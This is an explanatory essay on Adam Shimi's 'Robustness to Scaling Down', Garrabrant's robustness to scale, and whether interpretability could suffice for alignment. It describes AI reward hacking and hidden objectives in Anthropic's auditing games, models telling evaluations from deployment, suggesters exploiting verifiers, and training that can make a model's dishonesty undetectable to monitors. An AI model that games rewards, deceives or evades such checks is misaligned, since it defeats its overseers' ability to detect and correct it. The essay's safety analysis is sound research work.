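# Adam Shimi's "Robustness to Scaling Down: More Important Than I Thought"

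## Garrabrant's three kinds of robustness and the AI that predicts human approval

*Robustness to Scaling Down* is a short post about AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as the people it serves intend or would want. Adam Shimi published it on 23 July 2022, when he worked at the AI safety company Conjecture. Shimi trained as a theoretical computer scientist and completed a PhD in distributed computing theory in 2020, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021), which reports on grants including one that helped him move into AI research. By the time he wrote the post, he had turned to studying how alignment research produces knowledge.

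The post builds on an idea from four years earlier. In *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant (2018) asked what happens to an alignment scheme, a proposed method for making an AI aligned, when the AI turns out stronger or weaker than the scheme's designers expected. He called a proposal robust to scale if it survives changes in the AI's capabilities, or at least fails gracefully. Shimi later shifted the question from the AI's power to how well people carry out the scheme.

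Garrabrant wrote "to communicate, not to persuade". He allowed that developers might accept the risk and build a very capable AI that lacks this robustness, but said they should at least realize that they are doing so.

### Up, down and relative

A scheme is robust to scaling up if it does not depend on the AI staying below some level of power. To check for this, Garrabrant suggests imagining that the AI actually maximizes whatever it is optimizing for. If the designers expect it to do a task in one particular way, a smarter version may find a disastrous way they never thought of. The designers might also give the AI an incentive to do one thing and add restrictions so that the best way of doing it has a side effect they like. A smarter version gets around the restrictions and no longer produces the side effect.

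Conversely, a scheme is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the AI being powerful enough. Garrabrant's example is the AI that predicts human approval, which is discussed in more detail below.

Robustness to relative scale concerns differences in capability between the parts of a system. Suppose a suggester proposes plans and a verifier looks for problems in them. If the suggester becomes much stronger than the verifier, it may come up with plans that exploit the verifier's weaknesses, which makes the check worse than useless. Later in 2018, Garrabrant and Abram Demski, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), added an example from ordinary machine learning. In a generative adversarial network, two networks train against each other, and if one gets too strong, the training signal disappears and learning can stall.

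One reader, commenting on *Robustness to Scale*, was not very worried about this third kind because developers can often measure how capable the parts are relative to each other. The reader's own scheme needed only the modest assumption that one more training update does not make a model much better. Someone replied that in an asymmetric game, where the two sides do different jobs, training may improve one side faster than the other. The first reader agreed that those were the interesting cases. Suggesting plans and finding flaws in them is an asymmetric game of this kind.

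Garrabrant expected these differences in power to arise in practice because he thought AI was very early on a logistic curve of capabilities, an S-shaped curve that starts slowly and then climbs steeply. Large differences could therefore appear quickly, and he expected both the scaled-up and the "partially scaled up" versions of a system to exist at some point. The partial versions matter for scaling down because a scheme that is safe only at the top of the curve would be unsafe in the less capable versions that come first.

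### The AI that predicts what people would approve

The AI in the example uses predictions of humans to decide what to do. When it is fully scaled up, those predictions are completely accurate and it takes only actions that the predicted humans would approve of, so it does nothing that the real humans would have vetoed. That makes the AI as safe as their judgement. But its safety depends entirely on the predictions, because nothing else in the design prevents it from taking a bad action.

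A weaker AI would sometimes mispredict what people approve of. It loses some usefulness when it wrongly predicts a refusal, because it passes up a harmless action. But if it wrongly predicts approval, it does something people did not want, and the scheme does not flag the error because the action passed its test.

One such mistake may be minor, but Garrabrant worries that the errors may multiply "as you stack many predicted humans together". He does not describe the stack, but one example would be a predicted person who splits up a question too hard for a single person, passes the pieces to other predicted people and builds on their answers. A wrong answer low in the stack then becomes a premise for the next answer up. The final answer mixes human judgement with accumulated error, and the AI pursues it with all its competence, so it can end up optimizing for a seemingly random goal that no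 person ever held.

Some numbers show how fast this can happen. They are an illustration and do not come from Garrabrant. Let there be 100 stacked predictions, each right 99% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that all of them are right is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If the predictions are right 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 90%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) contains the same calculation for AI systems that work through long business tasks, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that at 99% accuracy, the chance of getting every step right falls below 50% at 69 steps. Cutting the error rate to a tenth allows a stack roughly ten times as long at the same odds, so a thousand predictions at 99.9% again have a 37% chance of all being right. How accurate the AI's predictions need to be therefore depends on how many of them the scheme stacks.

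The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful, and a formula based on it can underestimate or overestimate success on long tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on long chains of dependent calls to software services. The model GPT-5.5 passed single segments 94.9% of the time, which under the formula predicts success on about 35% of chains of twenty. It succeeded on 72.7%. Some of that gap is an artifact, since the grading of a long chain skips many of the intermediate checks, but some of it is probably real competence. In the other direction, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an experiment in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history made its later answers less accurate.

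Errors also don't always compound. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), a system called MAKER solved a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake. But every move in that puzzle has a known right answer, so the designers could estimate the error rate beforehand on a random sample of moves. There is no known right answer to check against when predicting whether a given person would approve of a novel action.

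The predicted humans' errors seem likely to be correlated, because a single AI makes all the predictions. If it misjudges how one person feels about privacy, it will probably misjudge the next person in the same way. This correlation raises the chance that the whole stack is right, but it also means that no member is in a position to catch the error when the stack is wrong.

Researchers have tested how well language models predict particular people by building "digital twins", models that receive a person's past answers and then respond to new questions as that person would. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that agents built in 2024 from interviews and surveys reproduced people's answers 86% as often as the same people reproduced their own answers later. Twins built on another dataset, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes as a four-wave survey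 of 2,058 Americans, reached about 72% accuracy, or 88% of the human benchmark. Those two figures imply that the people scored only about 82% when asked again, so it is unclear what a "completely accurate" prediction of a person would be.

Even these scores may overstate the models' ability, because a model can get a low average error by predicting the typical person every time, as *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) likewise found that their simulated respondents came closer to the spread of answers in a group but remained limited at predicting individuals. Answering a survey is very different from approving of an AI's actions, and stronger models may well do better. Still, a predictor that relies on the typical person will make the same mistake about everyone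 who is unusual, and a stack cannot correct this kind of shared error.

The arithmetic so far also leaves out that the AI searches for actions. Suppose, in another invented case, that it considers 1,000 actions, that people would approve only 10 of them, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time about each. On average, the predictor passes 9.9 of the 10 good actions and 9.9 of the 990 bad ones. People would have refused half of the actions that pass, even without any stacking.

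### Failing gracefully

Garrabrant hopes only that a weak AI can fail gracefully, because he says "you can't really make your system still work when it scales down". In the version he wrote with Demski for MIRI, the system may stop being useful, but it should fail safely and without unnecessary losses. The one-line definition in Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), that a solution "keeps working if the AI is not optimal or perfect", leaves out this allowance for failure. Taken literally, it sets a standard that Garrabrant thought nobody could meet.

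In the example, the AI might fail gracefully by doing nothing or asking a real person when its predictions are unreliable. The scheme as described has no such fallback.

One comment on *Robustness to Scale* compares a weak AI to a guard dog. The dog may mistake a police officer for an intruder and bite, where a human would have recognized the uniform. Owners deal with this by training the dog about police or by keeping it on a leash until a human approves. The commenter's equivalent for AI is containment, in which humans or a more powerful AI verify a weak system's actions before it takes them. That seems sensible for a weak AI, but it brings back the problem of relative scale, because containment is only as reliable as the humans or AI doing the verifying.

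### When testing answers the worry

The main objection in the 2018 discussion came from the same reader who was relaxed about relative scale. The reader saw no strong reason for concern if developers can confirm by testing that a component is well above the capability level at which the whole system would fail. Scaling up is different because nobody can test an AI that does not exist yet.

This answer is right for many systems. For example, a post office that uses a program to read postal codes knows what error rate it can tolerate and can count the errors, and tomorrow's envelopes will look much like today's. Once the program is comfortably more accurate than required, there is no need to ask what it would do if it were worse. Trained models also do not usually become weaker on their own.

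The predicted humans lack nearly all of this. The level at which the system would fail is unknown, since it changes with the depth of the stack. If developers settle on an error rate of one in a thousand, they need about 3,000 trials in a row without an error to show with 95% confidence that the AI does better. Each trial needs a known right answer, and the trials have to resemble the situations the AI will act in. An AI that acts in new ways will keep going beyond what its tests covered, even if it has not become any weaker. Another commenter, with a background in complex systems, was wary of even robust-looking properties for a similar reason, because "scale invariant" behaviour mostly holds only across some orders of magnitude.

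Testing is also limited if the AI might behave differently when it matters. In the MIRI essay's toy example, we want a program that only ever prints 1, a single 0 is a catastrophe, and we cannot read the code. Some programs print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. Among programs of a given length, the longest such delay grows faster than any computable function of the length, so in the worst case no practicable amount of watching is enough. This argument is more about hidden misbehaviour than weakness, since a merely poor predictor does not time its errors. But it also matters for measuring capability in practice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a summary of the report of that name, lists among its findings that models are learning to distinguish safety evaluations from deployment. If so, the capability measured in tests may differ from what the AI shows in use.

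The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Garrabrant and Demski grant in the MIRI essay that a lack of robustness does not necessarily rule out a proposal. Its designers then need "strong reason to think you're at the right scale", and a good test, where one exists, provides that reason.

When the forum reviewed its posts from 2018, Vanessa Kosoy praised Garrabrant's post for its contribution to the vocabulary of AI risk. The user habryka said that asking how a design holds up under scaling up was a go-to tool for judging proposals, but did not mention scaling down. In the 2018 discussion, one commenter was especially glad to have names for scaling down and relative scale, having never thought to watch for either. Another pointed out that machine learning researchers think about these two more often than scaling up, because the problems come up more frequently in today's systems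 and are harder to fix.

Shimi commented on Garrabrant's post around 2021, after rereading it with the approximations of alignment research in mind. He doubted that relative scale was as fundamental as the other two, since he saw no general reason for the parts of a system to differ much in power, especially when they learn by the same method. The earlier exchange about asymmetric games is a fair answer to that doubt. He reduced scaling up to the question "does it break in the limit of optimality?" and scaling down to "does it only work in the limit of optimality?" The scheme that relies on predicting human approval does not break in the limit, but it may well work only there. In Shimi's reading, the first question lets researchers use an approximation, studying a proposal as though the AI were optimal, and the second points to what may be wrong with that approximation.

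## Shimi's version: what if the plan is carried out less than perfectly?

Shimi saw little use in Garrabrant's robustness to scaling down until shortly before he wrote the post. He explains in *Robustness to Scaling Down* that it seemed to be a criticism of people whose solutions worked in the limit, "when no one had anything close to that".

Shimi changed his mind when he noticed that people often argue as if they had such a solution. They claim that if we solved one problem completely, the rest of alignment would follow. People can make this claim without having a scheme that works, so it is worth questioning long before anyone builds anything. His two examples are the claim that understanding how AI models work internally would be enough, and the claim that aligning one AI with one person would also solve the problem of aligning many AIs with many people.

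### From a weaker AI to a weaker solution

In Garrabrant's example, the AI itself carries out the alignment scheme, so a weaker AI means a weaker scheme. *Embedded Agency* (2019), the paper version of Garrabrant and Demski's MIRI essay, covers the same kind of case. A system works if it can exactly maximize some function, and the question is "is it safe if you approximate?" Here too, the AI does the approximating.

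Other plans depend mostly on what people do. Suppose a company has engineers inspect the inside of every model before release. The model may be extremely capable, but the inspection may be patchy because the engineers ran out of time or their tools missed something. Asking what would happen if the AI were weaker doesn't help much, since a weaker AI would probably be easier to inspect. Shimi therefore leaves the AI as it is and weakens the plan. His scaling-down test is to take an argument that solving X is enough and ask whether it still holds if we solve X less than perfectly.

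Garrabrant's example then becomes a special case. Shimi retells it a little loosely, as an AI that finds out what humans value and pursues it, whereas Garrabrant's AI checks its actions against predicted approval. In both versions, the argument is that alignment reduces to pointing an AI at what people want, and the plan needs an almost exact implementation.

One commenter on Garrabrant's post had suggested generalizing more broadly, to any property of the AI or its environment that could change and break alignment, and gave the example of a scheme that assumes unlimited computing power. How well people carry out a scheme is another such property.

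### What a reduction promises

Shimi calls these arguments "reductions", a term from theoretical computer science. Problem A reduces to problem B if a solution to B would let us build a solution to A. In 2021 he used reductions to argue that if an easier problem is impossible, a harder one is too. For example, someone who can run a marathon can also run 5 km, so if running 5 km were impossible, running a marathon would be too.

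The arguments he examines in 2022 use reductions as a reason for optimism, since solving some problem X would give us alignment. But this also means that X is at least as hard as alignment, apart from the work of turning a solution to X into a solution to alignment. So if X looks much easier than alignment, people are probably thinking of a weaker version of X than their argument needs.

An ordinary reduction also guarantees nothing about imperfect solutions. Suppose a host has a list of 100 people, and some pairs refuse to be in the same room. Striking off as few names as possible is the same problem as inviting as many guests as possible, so a perfect solution to one is a perfect solution to the other. If the host has to strike off at least 90 names, the largest possible party is 10. A quick method that strikes off 99 names exceeds the minimum by only 10%, but it leaves one guest instead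 of 10. If the minimum were 50, the same 10% error would leave 45 guests instead of 50.

Computer scientists use stricter kinds of reduction when they want approximate solutions to carry over. Shimi's test effectively checks whether an argument about alignment is of this stricter kind. The party example also shows why there is no general answer, because the loss from a small shortfall in X can be anywhere from negligible to almost total.

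### Questioning the assumption that X will be perfect

Shimi presents the test as a tool of "epistemological vigilance", which means constantly stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's theories and experiments. One of his examples of failing at this is a sociologist who asks children to sort their play into three categories chosen in advance, then treats the result as evidence that the categories are right. Shimi had written about epistemological vigilance the month before in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022). The term comes from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard, and the sociologists Pierre Bourdieu, Jean-Claude Chamboredon and Jean-Claude Passeron adopted it.

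Shimi lists six assumptions that work in much of science and engineering but may fail for alignment. An important one here is that we can safely try something, see how it fails and improve it. His example is the Apollo program, where parts broke all the time and engineers tested and fixed them until they stopped breaking. If alignment worked like this, we could start with a good solution to X and work towards a perfect one, and the scaling-down test would matter much less. Shimi doubts that alignment works this way, because a powerful AI with the wrong aims might not let us try again.

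Shimi asks little of other researchers: "You don't have to accept the issues, just to grapple with them." He objects to assumptions that shape people's work without anyone having considered them. The assumption that we will solve X completely can easily be one of these, because people can argue about what would follow from perfect X without mentioning how likely perfect X is.

With the assumption made explicit, Shimi's reasoning goes like this:

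1. If we solved X perfectly, that would be enough for alignment.
2. We will probably solve X only well.
3. So the fact that perfect X would be enough does not justify working on X alone.

For the sake of argument, Shimi accepts the first statement, that perfect X would be enough. Critics of a reduction usually attack it directly, by arguing that X is impossible, would take too long or misses the core of the problem. Accepting the statement lets Shimi avoid that debate, which may never end. He still thinks people should aim for very ambitious goals like X, but without betting everything on them.

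However, "we may need more than X" supports "we should do other work too" only if good X leaves a problem that other work could reduce. It could be that good X is also enough, or that nothing else we could work on would help.

### An example with numbers

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that research on X has three possible results, and that "success" means that the AI ends up aligned.

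| Result | Chance | Success with X alone | Success with X and other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect X | 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Good X | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Poor X | 30% | 0% | 0% |

If everyone works on X alone, the total chance of success is

$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.20 = 0.215.$$

If some people also do other work, it is

$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.50 = 0.395.$$

Other work raises the chance of success from 21.5% to 39.5%. All of the gain comes from the cases where X turns out good, so it does not depend on how well perfect X would work. A sceptic who thinks even perfect X would succeed only half the time would still calculate the same gain of 18 percentage points, so Shimi can grant the reduction without weakening his argument.

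Other work also takes people and money away from X. With these numbers, the loss to X would have to be very large to matter. Even if other work eliminated every chance of perfect X and left us with good X instead, the total would be 35%, still well above 21.5%.

Now suppose someone is much more optimistic, and gives perfect X a 90% chance and good X the remaining 10%. Other work then raises the total only from 87.5% to 90.5%. If it also cuts the chance of perfect X to 80%, with good X making up the difference, the total falls to 86%, so the other work does harm. It breaks even if it cuts the chance of perfect X by a little under 7 percentage points. So an optimist can skip other work without making a mistake in reasoning, but needs good grounds for the 90%.

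The gap between 20% and 50% matters as much as the chance of perfect X. If good X alone succeeded 45% of the time, other work would add only 3 points in the first case, and a small setback to X could cancel that gain. Shimi estimates none of these quantities in his post. In reply to a comment, he says there is no good reason to think a solution to the ambitious version is likely enough to justify neglecting everything else. His argument depends mostly on this judgement about the odds.

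The numbers also apply only if other work has to start before anyone knows how X will turn out. If that work could wait, the optimist would do best to put everything into X first and turn to other work only if X fell short. But theoretical research can take years, and X might turn out to be merely good just when people need something better. Vaniver, who nominated Garrabrant's post in the forum's review, gave robustness to scale as a main reason alignment work "should be front-loaded". The same reasoning applies here, since work that starts only after X falls short may come too late.

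### Does every approach fail the test?

Shimi's post received only five comments, one of them his own reply, and few people seem to have used his version of scaling down since. People have used Garrabrant's original terms much more. Buck, for example, wrote under Garrabrant's post, "I use them all the time".

The first commenter noticed that Shimi had changed the definition. The post's definition is about an imperfect AI, but its examples are about imperfect solutions. The commenter could imagine an approach that works with an imperfect AI, but found it hard to see how any approach could work if it was itself flawed, and asked for an example.

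Shimi agreed that he had changed the definition. He explained that in Garrabrant's example, a flaw in the AI also makes the scheme flawed, and that his own version extends this part of the idea to more settings. But he distinguished a flawed solution, which obviously might not work, from one that is "not the strongest version". He claimed that the reductions need an extremely ambitious version of X, that nobody was working on that version, and that people should therefore not neglect everything else. As an example of a plausible solution, he described combining tools for looking inside a model with a theory of what deception is, so that neither has to be enough on its own. The commenter was satisfied, and Shimi added a passage to the post to clarify the change of definition.

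A smoke alarm that covers only the kitchen can work perfectly. It solves a smaller problem well, and a family that knows this will put another alarm in the bedroom. An alarm that should cover the whole house but has a dead battery is flawed. Shimi's distinction holds here, but only if the family knows how much their alarm covers. If they believe the kitchen alarm covers the whole house, they are no safer in the bedroom than with the dead battery. Similarly, researchers who overestimate how complete their solution is will not do the other work that would make up for its limits.

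Shimi's wording, "less than perfectly", also leaves open how much less. Any plan fails if it is carried out badly enough, so the test is only informative if we ask about the quality we can realistically expect. Some arguments pass that test. For example, an engineer who designs a bridge for three times the expected load can argue that it will stand even if the steel is somewhat weaker than ordered. A plan with two safeguards can also pass. If each catches 90% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, together they catch 99%. Independence is a strong assumption, but the plan doesn't need either safeguard to be flawless.

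The same test applies to other work, since it would be unfair to compare a realistic, imperfect X with a perfect theory of deception. The 50% in the example must be the chance of success with other work as people would actually do it, and someone who expects little from that work should put the figure closer to 20%.

Failing the test is also no reason to drop an idea. One commenter on Garrabrant's original post worried that people might scrap bright but flawed proposals because they don't scale, when others could have repaired them. The commenter preferred that people publish such proposals and point out where they fail. Another commenter described their own designs for an AI that only answers questions, which were robust to scale only as long as the AI stayed confined. Knowing this about a design is useful because other researchers can then see which assumption to work on.

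Shimi's version leaves out Garrabrant's concern with failing gracefully. Shimi asks only whether the argument that X is enough still holds. An inspection that misses a problem and one that stops the release whenever the engineers are unsure might both be imperfect, but the second is much safer.

### Weakening one part of a system

Another commenter called the idea useful and paired it with the "omnipotence test", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and others had described on the website Arbital by 2016. In Yudkowsky's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, we imagine that an AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do something terrible, the design has a bug, even if nobody expects the AI to become that powerful. Yudkowsky compares this to NASA discovering that a rocket's engines would explode if four planets lined up. The engineers would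 fix the program even if that alignment were a hundred years away.

For example, developers might plan to watch an AI for unexpected gains in power and press a pause button if they see one. This works only if the gains come slowly enough for a person to react. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI itself detect a new capability and pause until the developers approve its use. He still wants measures such as shielding the hardware so it cannot send radio signals, but only as a second line of defence.

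The commenter pointed out that the omnipotence test makes the AI absurdly powerful while leaving human civilization as it is. Almost any AI that maximizes a goal would fail because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what we want once we optimize for it. Shimi's 2021 example was someone who puts on running shoes only to go running. Putting on the shoes is a good sign of exercise until the person tries to maximize how often they do it and spends the day changing shoes. According to the commenter, the traditional answer was to give the AI exactly the right goal, and the more recent one is to build an AI that does not maximize at all.

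The commenter takes scaling down to mean making some parts of a system ineffective and asking whether the other parts would take advantage. Human civilization can be one of those parts, since it holds the values the AI is meant to serve. The test is then whether the AI would cause trouble if people became bad at working out or expressing what they want.

The commenter's version is a third one, closer to Garrabrant's relative scale than to Shimi's test. It is stricter than Shimi's test about unlikely cases, because the commenter would weaken a part "even if that shouldn't plausibly happen", much as Yudkowsky counts a failure as a bug however improbable it is. Shimi's argument is about where to put research effort, so it depends on a merely good X being likely. Showing that a perfect X was almost certain would answer Shimi's argument but would not satisfy Yudkowsky.

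In the Arbital discussion, a participant called Paul objected to the stricter standard. He asked whether a system had to stay safe even if one of its parts became omniscient and the others did not. He thought this would be nice to have but ambitious, and he did not expect large differences in power to go unnoticed. He was also not persuaded by the argument that a system which fails at a large difference might fail at a small one, as long as developers can say fairly precisely how small is small enough. The reply was that the AI should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and then limit that part or shut down. Paul's point, like the earlier argument about testing, applies to Shimi's test too. A worse X would not matter if researchers could show that their X is good enough.

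As a next step, the commenter on Shimi's post suggested imagining that a capable adversary takes over one part of the system and uses it to undermine the rest. This is harder to withstand than a weak part. Suppose a verifier has to choose one of ten plans, one of which is harmful. A useless verifier that chooses at random picks the harmful plan 10% of the time, while one controlled by an adversary picks it every time. The commenter linked this to corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it, saying that the parts of a system should keep to their purposes and cooperate when someone repairs a part that has lost its purpose.

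## Would solving interpretability solve alignment?

Interpretability research tries to understand what goes on inside an AI model. A training program adjusts billions of numbers in a modern model until it performs well, and nobody fully knows how those numbers produce its behaviour. Shimi's first example of a reduction is the argument that solving interpretability would be enough for alignment. According to this argument, full or almost full interpretability would let us see everything an AI thinks and will do, so we could catch every problem before it causes harm. An automated supervisor could even run constantly and catch the problems for us.

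Shimi notes that the argument depends on a generous reading of "interpretability" that includes the ability to search efficiently for problems. A complete record of a city's phone calls would include every crime planned by phone, but it would be of little use to police who had to listen from the beginning. The argument also assumes that developers can do something about the problems they find. They can refuse to release a dangerous model, but they still need a way to make a safe one.

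According to Shimi, the usual objections from researchers who do conceptual alignment work (theoretical work on what the alignment problem is) are that interpretability is impossible, is too slow, or misses the essence of the problem. He sets these objections aside and asks what we could do with interpretability that is "merely good or great". Such tools would not reveal everything that matters for alignment, so the supervisor could miss some of it, and interpretability would no longer be enough by itself. Shimi says this does not make the research less valuable.

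In the comments, he suggested combining incomplete tools with a theory of deception, which shows what the other work could add. For example, deception could be defined as choosing words to make people believe a statement that the model internally represents as false. Researchers could then look for how the model represents truth and other people's beliefs, and ignore unrelated knowledge, such as what it knows about French cooking. They would have much less to understand, although they would still need to find every place where the model represents truth or people's beliefs. Someone who believed the reduction would have little reason to work on the definition.

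### Who came close to claiming this

Shimi names nobody who thought that solving interpretability would solve alignment, and the best-known optimists of the time claimed less. Chris Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI when Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) described how Olah expected the research to help. The most important benefit was a second chance to catch problems before releasing a model. Developers could use every tool they had to check what the model had learned, and throw it away if they found something dangerous. Olah wanted the tools to catch problems reliably, without having to "get lucky", but this benefit depended on the AI not actively trying to deceive the tools.

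Olah was unusual in believing that very strong interpretability was possible. He imagined turning a network into code that people could understand, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. He also expected models to become easier to interpret until they reached about human level, and harder after that as their concepts became alien to us. Olah called Hubinger's post a pretty accurate description of his views in a comment on it. His colleague Gabriel Goh explained in the same comments that the readable version should be able to replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. This standard is demanding, but accuracy is an average, so two networks with the same score could still behave differently in one case in a million, and that might be the case we care about.

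Evan Murphy went further in 2022, a little before Shimi's post, and described seven best cases for interpretability research. In the most ambitious one, researchers can fully understand any neural network reasonably quickly. Murphy thought such advances could solve the hardest part of alignment, but only when combined with another proposal for building the AI. He had noticed that all 11 proposals in Hubinger's 2020 overview depended on tools for looking inside models. Murphy also made a point very close to Shimi's: a lie detector for AI that was right 99% of the time would be impressive, but the remaining 1% might still be too risky.

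The nearest thing to a real reduction came out shortly after Shimi's post. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth argued that with great interpretability tools, we could skip most of the complicated schemes. His plan has three steps:

1. Find the AI's internal concept of what we want it to pursue, such as what its user intends.
2. Find the general-purpose search process with which the AI looks for ways to reach its goals.
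3. Rewire the search process so that it aims at the concept.

Wentworth assumes that the AI has such a concept and such a search process. If it does, the plan removes the inner alignment problem (making sure an AI pursues the goal its developers trained it for) but leaves the outer alignment problem (choosing the right goal). Wentworth calls this a "true reduction", though only of one part of alignment. He also tests the plan much as Shimi recommends. He writes that aiming a superintelligence at not quite the right target would be "game over", so he would prefer a target that fails gracefully.

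So it is hard to find anyone defending in print the reduction that Shimi argues against, though something close to it was a common belief. Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts. He has said that he used to think interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. That view makes interpretability necessary, whereas the reduction makes it sufficient, but people who hold either view have much the same reason to neglect other approaches.

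### Amodei's scan and Nanda's layers

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to an MRI scan that would have a high probability of revealing many kinds of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on reaching it within 5 to 10 years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, we might have only partial interpretability when it arrived.

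Amodei wrote that interpretability is "not an all-or-nothing matter", because every advance makes it easier to diagnose models. He added in a footnote that interpretability is not the only tool for reducing risk.

Nanda replied in May 2025. He had planned to refute the claim that only interpretability could reliably detect deception in advanced AI, but he changed the framing, though not the argument, after noticing that Amodei had not quite made that claim. Nanda expects interpretability to improve safeguards but not to make them highly reliable, which he loosely defines as having a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. The tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to check against, so they can't tell how much. Models also seem to contain a long tail of odd special-case rules alongside their cleaner parts. Finding a mechanism for deception would teach researchers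 a lot, but if they don't find one, they may have missed it.

Nanda recommends several imperfect layers of defence instead. For example, a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal signals, takes little compute, so it could run all the time and trigger a more compute-intensive check when it finds something suspicious. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating on its task. Nanda would combine such tools with methods that look only at what a model writes and does. He does not expect those methods to be highly reliable either, so his argument is not a reason to replace either kind of method with the other.

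Nanda says he is not very confident in this forecast, partly because he cannot predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover. Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarizes the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. Taken literally, that would still miss about a fifth of what the model is using.

### Missing one case in a hundred

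A tool that misses only 1% of dangerous models sounds almost good enough to rely on. But Olah's second chance involves throwing models away and trying again, and the risk then depends on how often training produces a safe model in the first place. Let $s$ be the share of training runs that do, and $m$ the share of dangerous models that the tool misses. If the tool passes every safe model, the chance that a model which passes is dangerous is

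$$\frac{(1-s)\,m}{s+(1-s)\,m}.$$

If half of all runs produce a safe model and the tool misses 1% of dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If only 1 run in 100 produces a safe model, that chance is about 50%. The tool is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second, developers reject many more dangerous models before one passes, which gives the tool more chances to miss one.

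If a second check misses 10% of dangerous models, and its errors are independent of the first tool's, the two together miss 0.1%, and the 50% falls to about 9%. Although the second check is much worse than the first, it removes most of the remaining risk. This is why Nanda values a layer that makes different mistakes from the others, even if it misses many things.

The problem gets worse if developers train the model on the tool's results. Rewarding a model when the tool rates it as honest can make it honest, or it can make its dishonesty undetectable to the tool. To use invented numbers, suppose this training raises the share of dangerous models the tool misses from 1% to 50%. Even if half of all runs still produce a safe model, a third of the models that pass are now dangerous. In 2019, Olah listed this kind of training as one benefit of interpretability because people could give a model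 feedback on how it reached an answer, but the same discussion included a warning that the model might learn to fool them.

By 2025 Amodei wanted to keep interpretability separate from training. He compared it to a test set, the questions that researchers hold back from a model's training so that they can measure it fairly. He thought developers should be very hesitant to train an important model directly on what the tools show, and should not even consult the tools too often when deciding how to change its training, because each use leaks a little information about the test. A supervisor that ran constantly, with developers correcting the model after each alarm, would create this problem.

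### What partial interpretability has achieved

Hubinger's account of Olah's views describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly alters a network and another has to find the change using only interpretability tools. The first researcher might, for instance, make the network label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. In 2025, Anthropic researchers played a much harder version with a language model. They taught the model about flaws in the systems that score answers during training, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from those systems.

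Four teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this, and three found the hidden objective. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal signals into separate concepts or "features", but they also tried unusual prompts and studied the training data, so it is hard to say how much interpretability achieved by itself. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools in these earlier experiments worked by leading auditors back to the training data. In a real case, training data that reveals the objective might be extremely rare or not exist.

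Sparse autoencoders also left most of the model unexplored. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found about 3% of them at best. Anthropic's attribution graphs, another method from 2025, trace how features lead to one another. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which then helps to produce "Austin". The researchers said these graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a supervisor that depended on the graphs would lack that insight for the other three quarters.

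The strongest auditing result of 2026 comes from natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's internal signals into readable text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with an activation, the list of numbers inside a model at one point in its processing. One copy of the model describes the activation in words. A second copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. Training rewards both for a close match, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The researchers measure the match as the fraction of variance explained,

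$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{average squared distance from the mean activation}}.$$

A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic then had an automated auditor use the tool, without access to the training data, to investigate a model with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The auditor found the motivation 12–15% of the time. Without the new tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed in more than five out of six attempts, on a model that Anthropic had deliberately made strange.

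Repeating the audit would help somewhat. If each attempt independently had a 13% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 94%. But the auditor would also produce many wrong answers, and someone would have to work out which answer was right. So the tool is most useful for suggesting explanations that people can test in other ways. Its descriptions need testing anyway because they can be false. One quoted "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain those words. An invented motive is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which is easy to check against the text.

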